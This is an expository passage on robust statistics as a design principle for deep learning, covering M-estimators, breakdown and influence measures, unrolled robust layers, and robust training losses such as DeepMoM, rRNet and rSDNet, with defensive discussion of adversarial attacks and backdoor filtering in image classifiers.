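# Robust statistics as a design principle for deep learning

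## Why averages are fragile and what robust statistics offers

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the right answer when part of the data is wrong or the assumed model holds only roughly. It developed in the 1960s from the problem of finding the centre of a set of measurements when some may be gross errors. Since about 2020, machine learning researchers have built its estimators into neural networks. Most layers combine many numbers into one by adding or averaging, and a faulty sensor or an attacker may control some of those numbers.

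The sums take slightly different forms. An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. A graph neural network, which works on data such as citation links or social ties, computes a new description of each node by averaging its neighbours' descriptions. An attention layer, the main component of the transformers behind current language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$ of vectors, with non-negative weights $a_j$ that sum to one. In each case, the step that combines many values into one is called aggregation.

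### From least squares to M-estimators

The mean of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the number $\theta$ that minimises the sum of squared distances

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative of the sum of squared distances $\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2$ to zero gives $\sum_i (x_i-\theta)=0$, so $\theta=\frac1n\sum_i x_i$. If each squared distance has a weight $a_i$, the solution is the weighted mean $\theta=\sum_i a_i x_i/\sum_i a_i$. An attention layer outputs a weighted mean, so its output solves a weighted least-squares problem. A neuron's sum is $n$ times the mean of the products $w_i x_i$, so it is also a least-squares solution, scaled by $n$.

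Squaring also makes the mean fragile. In the condition $\sum_i (x_i-\theta)=0$, each value pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from $\theta$, without limit. The five values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.0 and a median, or middle value in order of size, of 1.0. If 0.8 is replaced by 20, the mean rises to 4.84, far from all five values, while the median moves only to 1.1.

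Deleting outliers before averaging is less safe than it looks. The value 20 inflates the standard deviation of the corrupted sample to about 8.5, so 20 itself lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. No value in a sample of five can lie further out than that, so the common rule of discarding values more than three standard deviations from the mean would never discard anything from such a sample. More generally, Po-Ling Loh points out in her lecture notes *Robust statistics* (2023) that outliers are hard to recognise without an estimate that is already somewhat robust, and that several outliers together can mask one another.

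Robust statistics changes the objective instead. An M-estimator is any value that minimises a sum of penalties $\rho$ on the residuals $r_i=x_i-\theta$:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(x_i-\theta),\qquad\text{or, where }\rho\text{ has a derivative }\psi,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i-\hat\theta)=0 .$$

The function $\psi=\rho'$ measures how strongly a value at a given distance pulls on the estimate. The squared penalty gives the mean and the absolute value gives the median. Peter Huber introduced this class of estimators, including some that lie between the mean and the median, in the 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992). His best-known penalty is quadratic up to a threshold $k$ and linear beyond it, so the pull grows at first and then stays constant. Frank Hampel, the other founder of the field, credits Huber in *Introduction to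 Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Hampel, 1992) with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a parametric model to be approximately valid.

Redescending estimators go further than Huber's by reducing a value's pull on the estimate to zero once the value is far enough away. The simplest truncates the squared penalty at a threshold $c$. Another, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), grows like the absolute value near zero and is constant beyond a threshold $\gamma$. The table gives each penalty and the weight $w(r)=\psi(r)/r$ that a value with residual $r$ receives when we write the estimate as a weighted average.

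| Penalty | $\rho(r)$ | Weight $w(r)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | $r^2/2$ | $1$ |
| Absolute | $\lvert r\rvert$ | $1/\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Huber | $r^2/2$ up to $k$; $k\lvert r\rvert-k^2/2$ beyond | $1$ up to $k$; $k/\lvert r\rvert$ beyond |
| Truncated square (redescending) | $r^2/2$ up to $c$; $c^2/2$ beyond | $1$ up to $c$; $0$ beyond |
| MCP (redescending) | $\lvert r\rvert-r^2/(2\gamma)$ up to $\gamma$; $\gamma/2$ beyond | $1/\lvert r\rvert-1/\gamma$ up to $\gamma$; $0$ beyond |

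On the corrupted sample, the Huber estimate with $k=0.5$ is 1.175. It solves $(0.9+1.0+1.1+1.2)-4\theta+0.5=0$, where the value 20 contributes only the maximum pull of 0.5. A truncated square with $c=0.5$ gives a redescending estimate, which drops 20 altogether and equals the mean of the other four values, 1.05. This avoids the small permanent bias towards the outlier that remains in Huber's estimate.

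Despite that advantage, the truncated square is harder to minimize. The Huber objective is convex, so any minimum an algorithm reaches is the global one. The truncated square has a second, worse local minimum at $\theta=20$, and an algorithm that starts there stays there. At that point, the lone outlier fits perfectly and the four good values all count as outliers.

### Breakdown, influence and efficiency

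According to Loh's notes, a robust estimator should have near-optimal efficiency on clean data, change little under small deviations from the model, and not fail catastrophically under larger ones. Each requirement has its own measure.

The breakdown point deals with catastrophe. It is the smallest fraction of corrupted values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far,

$$\varepsilon^*(T;x)=\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{x'}\lvert T(x')-T(x)\rvert=\infty\Big\},$$

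where $x'$ runs over all samples that differ from $x$ in $m$ values. One value suffices to move a mean without limit, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which tends to zero. The median's tends to one half. So does that of a Huber estimate with a fixed threshold: $m$ corrupted values pull with a total force of at most $mk$, and the other $n-m$ can balance them as long as they are the majority. No estimator that moves along with its data when all the data move can beat one half, a result of Donoho and Huber that *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) cites. The reason is symmetry. If half the values sit in one cluster and half in a distant copy of it, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

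Hampel's contribution, first in his 1968 thesis, was a measure for small deviations. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let $F$ be the distribution of the clean data and $\delta_x$ a distribution with all its mass at the point $x$. The influence function is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

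the effect of an infinitesimal share of contamination at $x$, per unit of contamination. For the mean it equals $x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the true mean, and it grows without bound as $x$ moves away. For an M-estimator of a centre it is $\psi(x-\theta)/\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X-\theta)]$, that is, proportional to $\psi$. Choosing a penalty is therefore the same as choosing an influence function: unbounded for the square, flat at a distance for Huber, zero at a distance for a redescending penalty.

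A bounded $\psi$ limits only the quantity it is applied to. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes that in regression, where a model predicts a response $y$ from inputs $x$, a loss with a bounded derivative bounds the influence of corrupted responses when the inputs are fixed and clean. Corrupted inputs enter the formula separately and need their own treatment.

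Efficiency measures how much precision an estimate keeps on clean data. If the values are Gaussian, the median of a large sample has a variance $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times that of the mean, so it needs about 157 observations to match the precision that the mean gets from 100. Its efficiency is the inverse of that ratio, $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Huber's estimate exists largely to avoid this loss. With a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, it keeps about 95% of the mean's efficiency and still has a bounded influence function. In a network, a loss of efficiency would probably lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on uncorrupted inputs. The size of the drop depends on how Gaussian the values inside the layer are, which classical theory does not address.

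### Turning an estimator into layers

Apart from special cases such as the mean, an M-estimate has no closed formula. The usual way to compute one is iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS). Since $\psi(r)=w(r)\,r$, the condition $\sum_i\psi(x_i-\theta)=0$ becomes

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i-\theta)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(x_i-\theta)} .$$

The unknown $\theta$ stands on both sides, so the algorithm starts from a guess, computes the weights, takes the weighted average, and repeats with the result as the new guess. For the penalties in the table each such average minimises a quadratic that lies above the true objective and touches it at the current guess, so the objective never rises. (The absolute value and the MCP need a small constant in the denominator, because $1/\lvert r\rvert$ explodes at zero.)

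If the Huber estimate for the corrupted sample starts from the median, 1.1, the residuals are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 18.9. The first four lie within the threshold of 0.5, so those values get weight 1, and the value 20 gets $0.5/18.9\approx0.026$. The weighted average is $(4.2+0.026\times20)/4.026\approx1.1745$, which is within 0.001 of the final answer after one step. Starting from the mean takes longer, with successive estimates of 4.84, 2.17, 1.35 and 1.176. The truncated-square estimate can't start from the mean, because all five values lie more than 0.5 from 4.84 and so get weight zero.

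These steps are subtractions, divisions and weighted averages, which a neural network can perform and train through. Running a fixed number $K$ of them inside a network is an example of unrolling, also called unfolding. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) traces the technique to Gregor and LeCun and describes it as treating each update of an optimisation algorithm as a layer, so that $K$ updates form a network with shared parameters. Gregor and LeCun unrolled ISTA, an algorithm that finds solutions with few non-zero entries. The result, LISTA, fixes the number of iterations in advance and learns parts of the update from data. *Deep Unfolding* (2025) regards LISTA as the origin of the field.

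The general recipe for a robust layer follows. Write the layer's average as the solution of a least-squares problem, put a more forgiving penalty in place of the square, and unroll a few steps of the solver where the average used to be. In a network the values are usually vectors, so the length $\lVert v_j-z\rVert$ of the difference between a vector $v_j$ and the current estimate $z$ takes the place of $\lvert r\rvert$, and each vector gets one weight. For attention, a step becomes

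$$z^{(t+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_j\,w\big(\lVert v_j-z^{(t)}\rVert\big)\,v_j}{\sum_j a_j\,w\big(\lVert v_j-z^{(t)}\rVert\big)} ,$$

with $z^{(0)}$ the ordinary attention output. The layer computes its original weights $a_j$ as before, and the robust factor only scales them down for vectors far from the consensus.

Each step takes about as much computation as another round of averaging, but a network that stops after $K$ steps only approximates the M-estimate. In the five-number example, a single Huber step from the mean of 4.84 brings the estimate to 2.17, which is much better but still well above the M-estimate of 1.175. The guarantees of the previous pages apply to the exact minimiser and only partly to a truncated solver.

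### Contamination and dense perturbation

Everything so far concerns contamination, in which arbitrary values replace a fraction of the data and the rest stay clean. A few forged links in a graph, a swapped word in a sentence or a sticker on a photographed road sign roughly fit this description. Most research on attacks against image classifiers instead studies dense perturbations, which change every input value by a small, bounded amount.

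A high breakdown point does not guarantee robustness to dense perturbations. Adding $\varepsilon$ to each of the five values raises the mean, the median and any other sensible estimate of the centre by $\varepsilon$.

*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robustness in wireless sensing and communication, distinguishes contamination from dense perturbation using distances between distributions. Contamination is small in total variation, which measures how much of the data has changed but not how far it moved. Dense perturbation is small in Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of data that moved by the distance it travelled. Neither distance bounds the other. Moving 1% of the data to infinity is a change of 0.01 in total variation and an infinite one in Wasserstein distance, while nudging all the data by 0.01 can change total variation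 by 1, its maximum. The two cases also need different penalties. Wang and colleagues require $\psi$ to be bounded against contamination and Lipschitz continuous against dense perturbation, which means that a small change in a value can change its pull only by a proportionate amount. The mean's $\psi$ is Lipschitz but unbounded, and the median's is bounded but jumps at zero. Huber's function meets both conditions, so the damage has a finite bound in either case, though not necessarily a smaller one than the mean's.

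How the estimators compare when an adversary may touch everything is the subject of Lai and Bayraktar (2018), *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*. Their attacker sees the whole sample of $N$ values and may change all of them, subject to a budget on the average size of the changes, $\frac1N\sum_n\lvert\Delta x_n\rvert^p\le\eta^p$. The adversarial influence function (AIF) is the largest shift that the attacker can cause, divided by $\eta$, as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. For M-estimators of a centre and $p>1$ they prove that

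$$\mathrm{AIF}=\frac{\Big(\frac1N\sum_n\lvert\psi'(r_n)\rvert^{\frac{p}{p-1}}\Big)^{\frac{p-1}{p}}}{\Big\lvert\frac1N\sum_n\psi'(r_n)\Big\rvert}\ \ge\ 1 ,$$

with equality when $\psi'$ is the same at every data point. The plain mean satisfies that condition on any data and for any $p$. Within this class, then, the estimator that classical robust statistics set out to replace is the most robust one available.

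A small change to a value beyond the threshold has no effect on Huber's estimate, because the value's pull has already reached the maximum. Locally, the estimate therefore depends only on the values inside the threshold. These make up a fraction $\beta$ of the sample, and each has weight $1/(\beta N)$ instead of $1/N$. For $p=2$, an attacker who uses the whole budget on them achieves an AIF of $\sqrt{1/\beta}$, or about 1.12 in the corrupted sample, where $\beta$ is 0.8. Lai and Bayraktar also derive a formula for trimmed means, which discard a share of the values at each end. The extreme case is the median, where only the middle value is left. For five values, the formula then gives an AIF of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, which the attacker achieves by using the whole budget on that value.

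The gap between Huber's estimate and the mean closes when the attacker may move each value by at most $\eta$, as is usual in image attacks. The attacker can no longer concentrate its effort on a few values, and the AIF becomes $\sum_n\lvert\psi'(r_n)\rvert/\lvert\sum_n\psi'(r_n)\rvert$, which is 1 whenever $\psi$ never decreases, as with both of these estimators. A smooth redescending $\psi$ must decrease somewhere as it returns to zero, and the ratio exceeds 1 when data fall in that region. By this measure, the estimators that handle gross outliers best can therefore do worse than the mean.

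Lai and Bayraktar treat the conflict as a trade-off and solve for the $\psi$ with the smallest AIF (for $p=2$) among non-decreasing functions whose ordinary influence stays below a chosen limit. The solution flattens in the tails, much as Huber's does, and its AIF falls towards 1, the value for the mean, as the limit loosens. The analysis covers estimates of a single number and, as they say, only vanishingly small corruption, so it does not rule out that a robust layer helps a deep network against dense attacks of realistic size. But it does mean that the classical case for robust estimators gives no reason to expect such help, and the evidence would have to come from experiments.

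Depth can also turn sparse contamination of the input into a dense perturbation. If an attacker changes one token of a sentence, the first attention layer spreads the change, and the next layer receives slightly altered vectors for all the tokens.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in timing. Poisoning corrupts the data a model trains on, while evasion corrupts the inputs to a trained model. Robust aggregation inside a network mostly targets evasion, and robust training losses mostly target poisoning and accidental labelling errors.

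The attacker's knowledge matters more when judging a defence. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. The earlier estimate, for example, starts from the median and ignores everything more than 0.5 away. An attacker who replaces 0.8 with 20 shifts it from 1.0 to 1.05. One who knows the threshold chooses 1.6 instead. The median is then 1.1, so the forged value lies exactly on the boundary and keeps its full weight, and the estimate becomes 1.16. The shift is still bounded, as expected from the theory, but it is about three times as large as under the crude attack. Tests that use only crude attacks therefore overstate the strength of a defence. So do tests affected by gradient masking, where a defence looks strong only because it deprives gradient-based attacks of useful gradients.

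### Robustness as part of the architecture

Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University, whose group developed several of the designs in this field, gave the most explicit statement of the programme in a talk at the 2025 AAAI conference. In *Harnessing Robust Statistics for Trustworthy AI*, Liu (2025) describes a single framework that "incorporates robustness as the core inductive bias in deep learning architecture". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's structure before any training. The assumption built into a convolution, for example, is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. In Liu's framework, the assumption is that some of the values entering a layer may be bad. Adversarial training instead keeps the architecture unchanged and trains it on inputs that an attack has perturbed.

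Liu's abstract presents natural and adversarial perturbations as one problem and doesn't separate contamination from dense changes, though the theory above supports the framework much better for contamination. The work it lists includes graph networks derived from robust regression and signal denoising, attention layers derived from the weighted least-squares view, and a method for certifying the robustness of deep equilibrium models, networks whose output is the fixed point of a repeated layer. The most recent work examines whether a trained model can be made more robust without changing its parameters. This is reasonable to try with the IRLS recipe, because the reweighting steps need a penalty and a threshold but no new trained weights.

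## Training losses that limit the pull of corrupted examples

The training objective is the most direct place to use a robust estimator in deep learning. Training minimises the average loss $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. Each update follows the average of the examples' gradients, so a few bad examples can distort training much as a few outliers distort a mean. Robust training losses do not change the architecture, so the trained model takes no extra compute to run.

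### How a few labels come to dominate

In regression, the network predicts a number $\mu(x_i;\theta)$ from the input $x_i$, and the residual is $r_i=y_i-\mu(x_i;\theta)$. For a penalty $\rho$ with derivative $\psi$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(r_i)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu(x_i;\theta).$$

Squared error has $\psi(r)=r$ (up to a constant). Suppose that in a batch of 32 examples, 31 have residuals of 0.1 and one has a mistyped response and a residual of 10. If the vectors $\nabla_\theta\mu$ have similar lengths, the bad example contributes about three times as much to the gradient as the other 31 combined, even when their contributions all point in the same direction.

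Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. The network computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the labelled class's logit is $p_y-1$. The size of this derivative, which is the label's pull on its logit, is therefore at most 1, although the loss has no upper limit. But the pull is largest for the labels with the lowest probabilities, and in a partly trained network these include most of the wrong ones. If 90 correct labels have a probability of 0.99 and 10 wrong labels have a probability of 0.01, the total pull is 0.9 from the correct labels and 9.9 from the wrong ones. A large enough network keeps fitting the wrong labels until it has memorised them.

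A bounded loss flattens out for badly fitted examples, so their pull falls to zero. A trimmed loss averages only the $h$ smallest per-example losses. Trimming requires guessing how many examples are bad, and it also discards examples that are correct but hard. Many practitioners already use a milder remedy, gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, describes clipping as essentially a Huber version of the loss.

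### Corrupted inputs and the zero breakdown of convex losses

A bounded $\psi$ limits the pull of a corrupted response. But a corrupted input also changes the factor $\nabla_\theta\mu(x_i;\theta)$, which multiplies $\psi$ and may be very large for an extreme input. Statisticians call this effect leverage. According to Werner, corrupted inputs require a loss whose gradient falls back to zero, which bounds the loss itself.

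A single corrupted point can determine the line fitted by absolute error if its input is large enough. Take ten clean points with $y=x$ at $x=0.1,0.2,\dots,1.0$, add one corrupted point at $x=6$, $y=-60$, and fit $y=\theta x$. The correct slope, $\theta=1$, has a total loss of 66, all of it from the corrupted point. The slope $\theta=-10$ passes through the corrupted point and has a lower total loss, $11\times5.5=60.5$, all of it from the clean points. The best line passes through the corrupted point whatever its $y$, because its input of 6 exceeds 5.5, the sum of the clean inputs, so an attacker can obtain any slope by choosing $y$.

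Huber's loss and every other convex penalty fail in the same way if the corrupted input is large enough, because a convex penalty that rises at all must keep rising at least linearly. One corrupted example out of $n$ is enough, and that fraction, $1/n$, tends to zero as the data grow. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) cites later work by Werner for the corresponding statement about neural networks, that training with convex M-losses, including absolute error, has a breakdown point of zero in regression problems with leverage points.

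With clean inputs, absolute error keeps the slope bounded as long as the inputs of the examples with bad responses sum to less than the inputs of the rest. Capping the loss removes this condition on leverage in this example. If each point can contribute at most 0.5, the total loss is 0.5 for a slope of 1 and 5 for a slope of −10.

Corruption can also affect single entries of the data table. If each entry is independently wrong with a probability of 1% and every example has 100 inputs, about 63% of the examples contain at least one wrong entry. A loss that limits the influence of whole examples then cannot rely on a clean majority. Werner therefore distinguishes this cell-wise contamination from the corruption of entire examples.

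### DeepMoM and the median block

The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of bad examples without requiring a new penalty. It splits the examples into $K$ blocks of equal size, averages the losses within each block and takes the median of the $K$ averages. One outlier can spoil only one block, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) requires at least twice as many blocks as outliers. With one block the estimator is the ordinary mean, and with one block per example ($K=n$) it is the median of the individual losses.

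Huang and Lederer (2021), in *DeepMoM*, apply this idea to neural networks. They are mainly concerned with accidental corruption from measurement errors, unreliable sources and convenience sampling. Their objective compares the network's parameters $\theta$ with those of a rival network, $\gamma$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\gamma\ \operatorname*{median}_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{\lvert B_k\rvert}\sum_{i\in B_k}\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\gamma)\big],$$

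where $B_k$ is the $k$-th block. With ordinary means the rival would make no difference, since the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. Medians lack this property. Comparing the two networks example by example also removes some of the noise they share: the difference between two squared errors, $(y-f)^2-(y-g)^2=(f-g)(f+g-2y)$, grows only linearly in a bad response $y$, while each squared error grows quadratically.

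Each update computes the average difference in every block and finds the block with the median value. The algorithm then uses that block alone to take a gradient step that lowers the objective in $\theta$ and one that raises it in $\gamma$. *Robust classification via MOM minimization* (2018) also takes gradient steps on the median block. The procedure also gives a measure of how typical each example is because, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* observes, regular examples often land in the median block and outliers mostly do not.

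The number of blocks is the tuning parameter. If 10% of the examples are bad and the blocks are random, a block of six is clean with probability 0.53 and a block of seven with probability 0.48, so with blocks larger than six, most would typically be contaminated. At 1% contamination, blocks can hold up to 68 examples. Small blocks tolerate more bad data, but each update then uses very few examples and is therefore noisy.

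Huang and Lederer tested the method in simulated regressions with corrupted outputs and with corrupted inputs. The results somewhat overstate how well the robust methods perform, because Huang and Lederer chose the number of blocks, and the threshold for the competing Huber loss, by the lowest test error, which a user with only corrupted data can't do. Their convergence result also assumes a network that fits the data perfectly, and they did not test adversarial attacks.

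### A redescending loss for regression networks

Ghosh and Jana start from maximum likelihood. With Gaussian errors, least squares is the same as choosing the model whose density is closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Their method, rRNet, replaces it with the β-divergence between a data density $g$ and a model density $f$,

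$$d_\beta(g,f)=\int\Big\{f^{1+\beta}-\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)f^{\beta}g+\frac1\beta\,g^{1+\beta}\Big\}.$$

The factor $f^\beta$ is what provides the robustness, since it is small wherever the model considers the data improbable. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})^{\beta}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta}}-\frac{1+\beta}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta r_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right]+\frac1\beta .$$

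For a fixed $\sigma$, this is an M-estimator with a redescending pull proportional to $r\,e^{-\beta r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. At $\beta=0.3$, an example three standard deviations out keeps 26% of its least-squares weight, and an example five out keeps about 2%. As $\beta$ tends to zero, the method approaches maximum likelihood.

Robustness reduces precision on clean data. For the centre of a Gaussian sample, the efficiency relative to the mean is about 99% at $\beta=0.1$, 92% at 0.3, 84% at 0.5 and 65% at 1. Ghosh and Jana advise against values of $\beta$ above 1 for this reason.

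The algorithm alternates between the weights and the error scale:

1. It starts from randomly initialised weights and estimates $\sigma$ from the median absolute deviation of the residuals, which outliers can barely move.
2. It holds $\sigma$ fixed and trains the weights for 100 passes through the data with Adam, a standard gradient method.
3. It holds the weights fixed and finds the best $\sigma$ above a small floor, set at 0.001 in the experiments.
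4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling appreciably.

If each weight update lowers the loss sufficiently and each scale update is exact, the loss never rises and every limit point is stationary. At a stationary point the gradient is zero or, for networks with kinks, zero is among the generalised gradients. With random mini-batches, the guarantee holds only in expectation. A stationary point may still be a poor local minimum, as with the truncated square.

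Without a floor on $\sigma$, the loss can fall without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. This happens whenever the network fits more than a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)^{3/2}$ of the examples exactly, which is about 20% at $\beta=0.3$. A large network can often fit nearly all the examples, including the bad ones, so its result may depend on the floor and on when training stops.

Ghosh and Jana prove robustness in both classical senses. For every $\beta>0$, a bad response has a bounded influence on the weights, the scale and the predictions, however extreme the response. They extend the bound to varying inputs by assuming that the gradients $\nabla_\theta\mu(x_i;\theta)$ are bounded. Whether this holds depends on the activation function $\phi$. In a network with one hidden unit, $\mu=a+w\,\phi(b+vx)$, the derivative with respect to $v$ is $w\,\phi'(b+vx)\,x$. For a sigmoid, $\phi'$ shrinks exponentially,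 which keeps the product bounded if $v\neq0$. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the more common choice, has $\phi'=1$ whenever it is active, so the derivative grows in proportion to the input. The extended bound therefore applies to ReLU networks only if the inputs stay within a fixed range.

The breakdown point of the fitted predictions and scale is one half for all $0<\beta\le1$ and zero for $\beta=0$. The theorem requires the clean data to follow the assumed model and the corruption to affect only the responses, not the inputs. The corrupted responses must also have a density and tend to infinity, so the theorem does not cover moderate outliers placed where they do the most harm. The result is not directly comparable with the zero breakdown point of absolute error, which depends on extreme inputs.

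The simulations do include such inputs. Ghosh and Jana fitted networks to seven known functions, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each, and corrupted up to 30% of the examples. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data for two of the functions. One is a rapidly oscillating Doppler curve, where only the responses were corrupted. The other is a surface with three bumps, where the corrupted examples had responses around 10 and inputs drawn from a square ten times as wide as the clean one. Tukey's loss is a classical redescending penalty.

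| Training loss | Doppler, clean | Doppler, 30% corrupted | Bumps, clean | Bumps, 10% corrupted | Bumps, 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.4102 | 0.0048 | 0.0562 | 0.2300 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0256 | 0.0052 | 0.0646 | 0.2201 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0667 | 0.0044 | 0.0482 | 0.2244 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0181 | 0.0066 | 0.0046 | 0.0126 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.3148 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0913 |
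| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0140 | 0.0045 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 |

On the Doppler curve, absolute error reduces the damage from 30% corruption by a factor of 16. On the bumps, absolute error does about as badly as squared error, while the redescending losses still perform well. This is expected from the leverage argument, though the two tasks also differ in network and corruption severity. The choice of $\beta$ also matters, since 0.1 is best for the bumps at 10% corruption but fails at 30%.

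A redescending shape isn't sufficient by itself. On a third function, a spiral, with 10% of the responses corrupted, Tukey's loss had a test error of 0.0639, compared with 0.0325 for squared error and 0.0118 for $\beta=0.3$. The study provides less evidence about trimming, because its trimmed squared loss matches ordinary squared error to four decimal places throughout the Doppler experiment, so the rule that chose how much to trim probably discarded nothing.

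On three real datasets (aerofoil noise, concrete strength and Boston house prices), the best $\beta$ gave cross-validated errors 22%, 22% and 16% lower than squared-error training. At $\beta=1$, almost all of this gain disappeared. The error measure excludes the largest 20% of errors, which favours any method that ignores hard examples, and nobody knows how many of those examples were faulty. Ghosh and Jana also chose $\beta$ using the score they report. Within these limits, the improvement over squared error looks real, but its reported size is probably somewhat optimistic.

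### rSDNet and the claim to cover adversarial attacks

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, carry the approach over to classification. Cross-entropy also minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, in this case between the observed label and the network's class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$. rSDNet uses the S-divergences instead, a family with two tuning parameters, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Apart from a constant, the loss on an example with label $y$ is

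$$\frac1A\left[\sum_{j=1}^J p_j^{1+\beta}-\frac{1+\beta}{B}\,p_y^{B}\right],\qquad A=1+\lambda(1-\beta),\quad B=\beta-\lambda(1-\beta),$$

and Jana and Ghosh require both $A$ and $B$ to be positive. A larger $\beta$ gives more robustness and less efficiency, while $\lambda$ makes finer adjustments. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the β-divergence again, and $\beta=1$ gives the squared distance between the label and the probabilities. Adam minimises the loss in the usual way, without an error scale to estimate.

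Since $B$ is positive, $p_y^B$ stays between 0 and 1 and the loss is bounded. With two classes, $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, rSDNet's pull on the label's logit goes from 0.53 to 0.51, 0.16 and 0.015 as $p_y$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Under cross-entropy, the pull rises from 0.5 to almost 1. An example with $p_y=0.01$ thus pulls about a third as hard as one with $p_y=0.5$ under rSDNet, and about twice as hard under cross-entropy.

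But the loss also weakens the pull of confidently correct examples, and with two classes and $\lambda=0$ it weakens the pull of correct and wrong examples by exactly the same factor. In the earlier case of 90 correct and 10 wrong labels, the wrong ones still outweigh the correct ones by 11 to 1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss for $\lambda=0$ leads to the same probabilities as cross-entropy. If random errors flip 10% of the labels at every input, a network trained with either loss gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and still predicts that class. The advantage must come from finite training, where the weaker pull slows the memorisation of individual mislabelled examples.

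Jana and Ghosh claim that rSDNet is robust to both label noise and adversarial attacks, which they present as contamination of the data. They list theoretical guarantees under uniform label noise and infinitesimal contamination of the features. This reasoning suits perturbed images in the training set, which the loss can downweight when their labels look improbable. Evasion attacks, however, happen after training, when the loss is no longer used, and a clean training set contains no perturbed images to downweight. Training with rSDNet could still make a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but nothing in the formula penalises such sensitivity.

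That half of the claim therefore needs experimental evidence. The abstract reports better robustness to attacks on three image benchmarks, with competitive clean accuracy, but doesn't name the attacks or give their strength. Both details matter because a bounded loss can produce gradient masking. When a two-class network assigns 0.9999 to the correct class, the gradient of the loss with $\beta=0.5$ is about 66 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. An attack that uses the gradient of the training loss may lose it to rounding or stop too early. An adaptive attacker would instead use the gradient of cross-entropy or of the gap between the logits. Establishing that rSDNet resists evasion would require tests with such attacks, at a stated perturbation size, and a comparison with an adversarially trained network.

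### Filtering poisoned examples by their features

A low loss doesn't prove that an example is clean. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a small trigger, such as a coloured square, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The network soon learns to predict that class from the trigger, and a robust loss then keeps the poisoned images because they fit well. Filters instead use learned features, the vectors that a trained network computes in a late layer. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) takes all examples with the same label, finds the direction in which their features vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it before retraining. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the features has a mean shifted by $\Delta$, with the same spread as the rest, the covariance matrix gains a term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$.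 With 5% poison, a shift of 4.6 standard deviations doubles the variance in that direction. Larger natural variation in another direction can hide a smaller shift. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the mean and covariance of the clean features robustly and rescales all features so that the clean ones vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned group easier to find. Both methods need the poisoned examples to form a distinct group in feature space, and a poisoner who knows the filter can try to make them blend in.

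## Median aggregation in graph neural networks and its re-test

A robust loss stops working when training ends. From then on the network averages whatever values it receives, and in a graph neural network an outsider can often choose some of them. Consider a citation graph, in which each node is a paper, its features record the words it contains, and the network predicts its topic. The standard model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes a new description of node $v$ in layer $l$ as

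$$\mathbf h_v^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}A_{vu}\,\mathbf h_u^{(l-1)}\mathbf W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $A_{vu}$ is the weight of the link between $u$ and $v$, and $\mathbf W^{(l)}$ is a learned matrix. Apart from its scale, the sum is a weighted mean.

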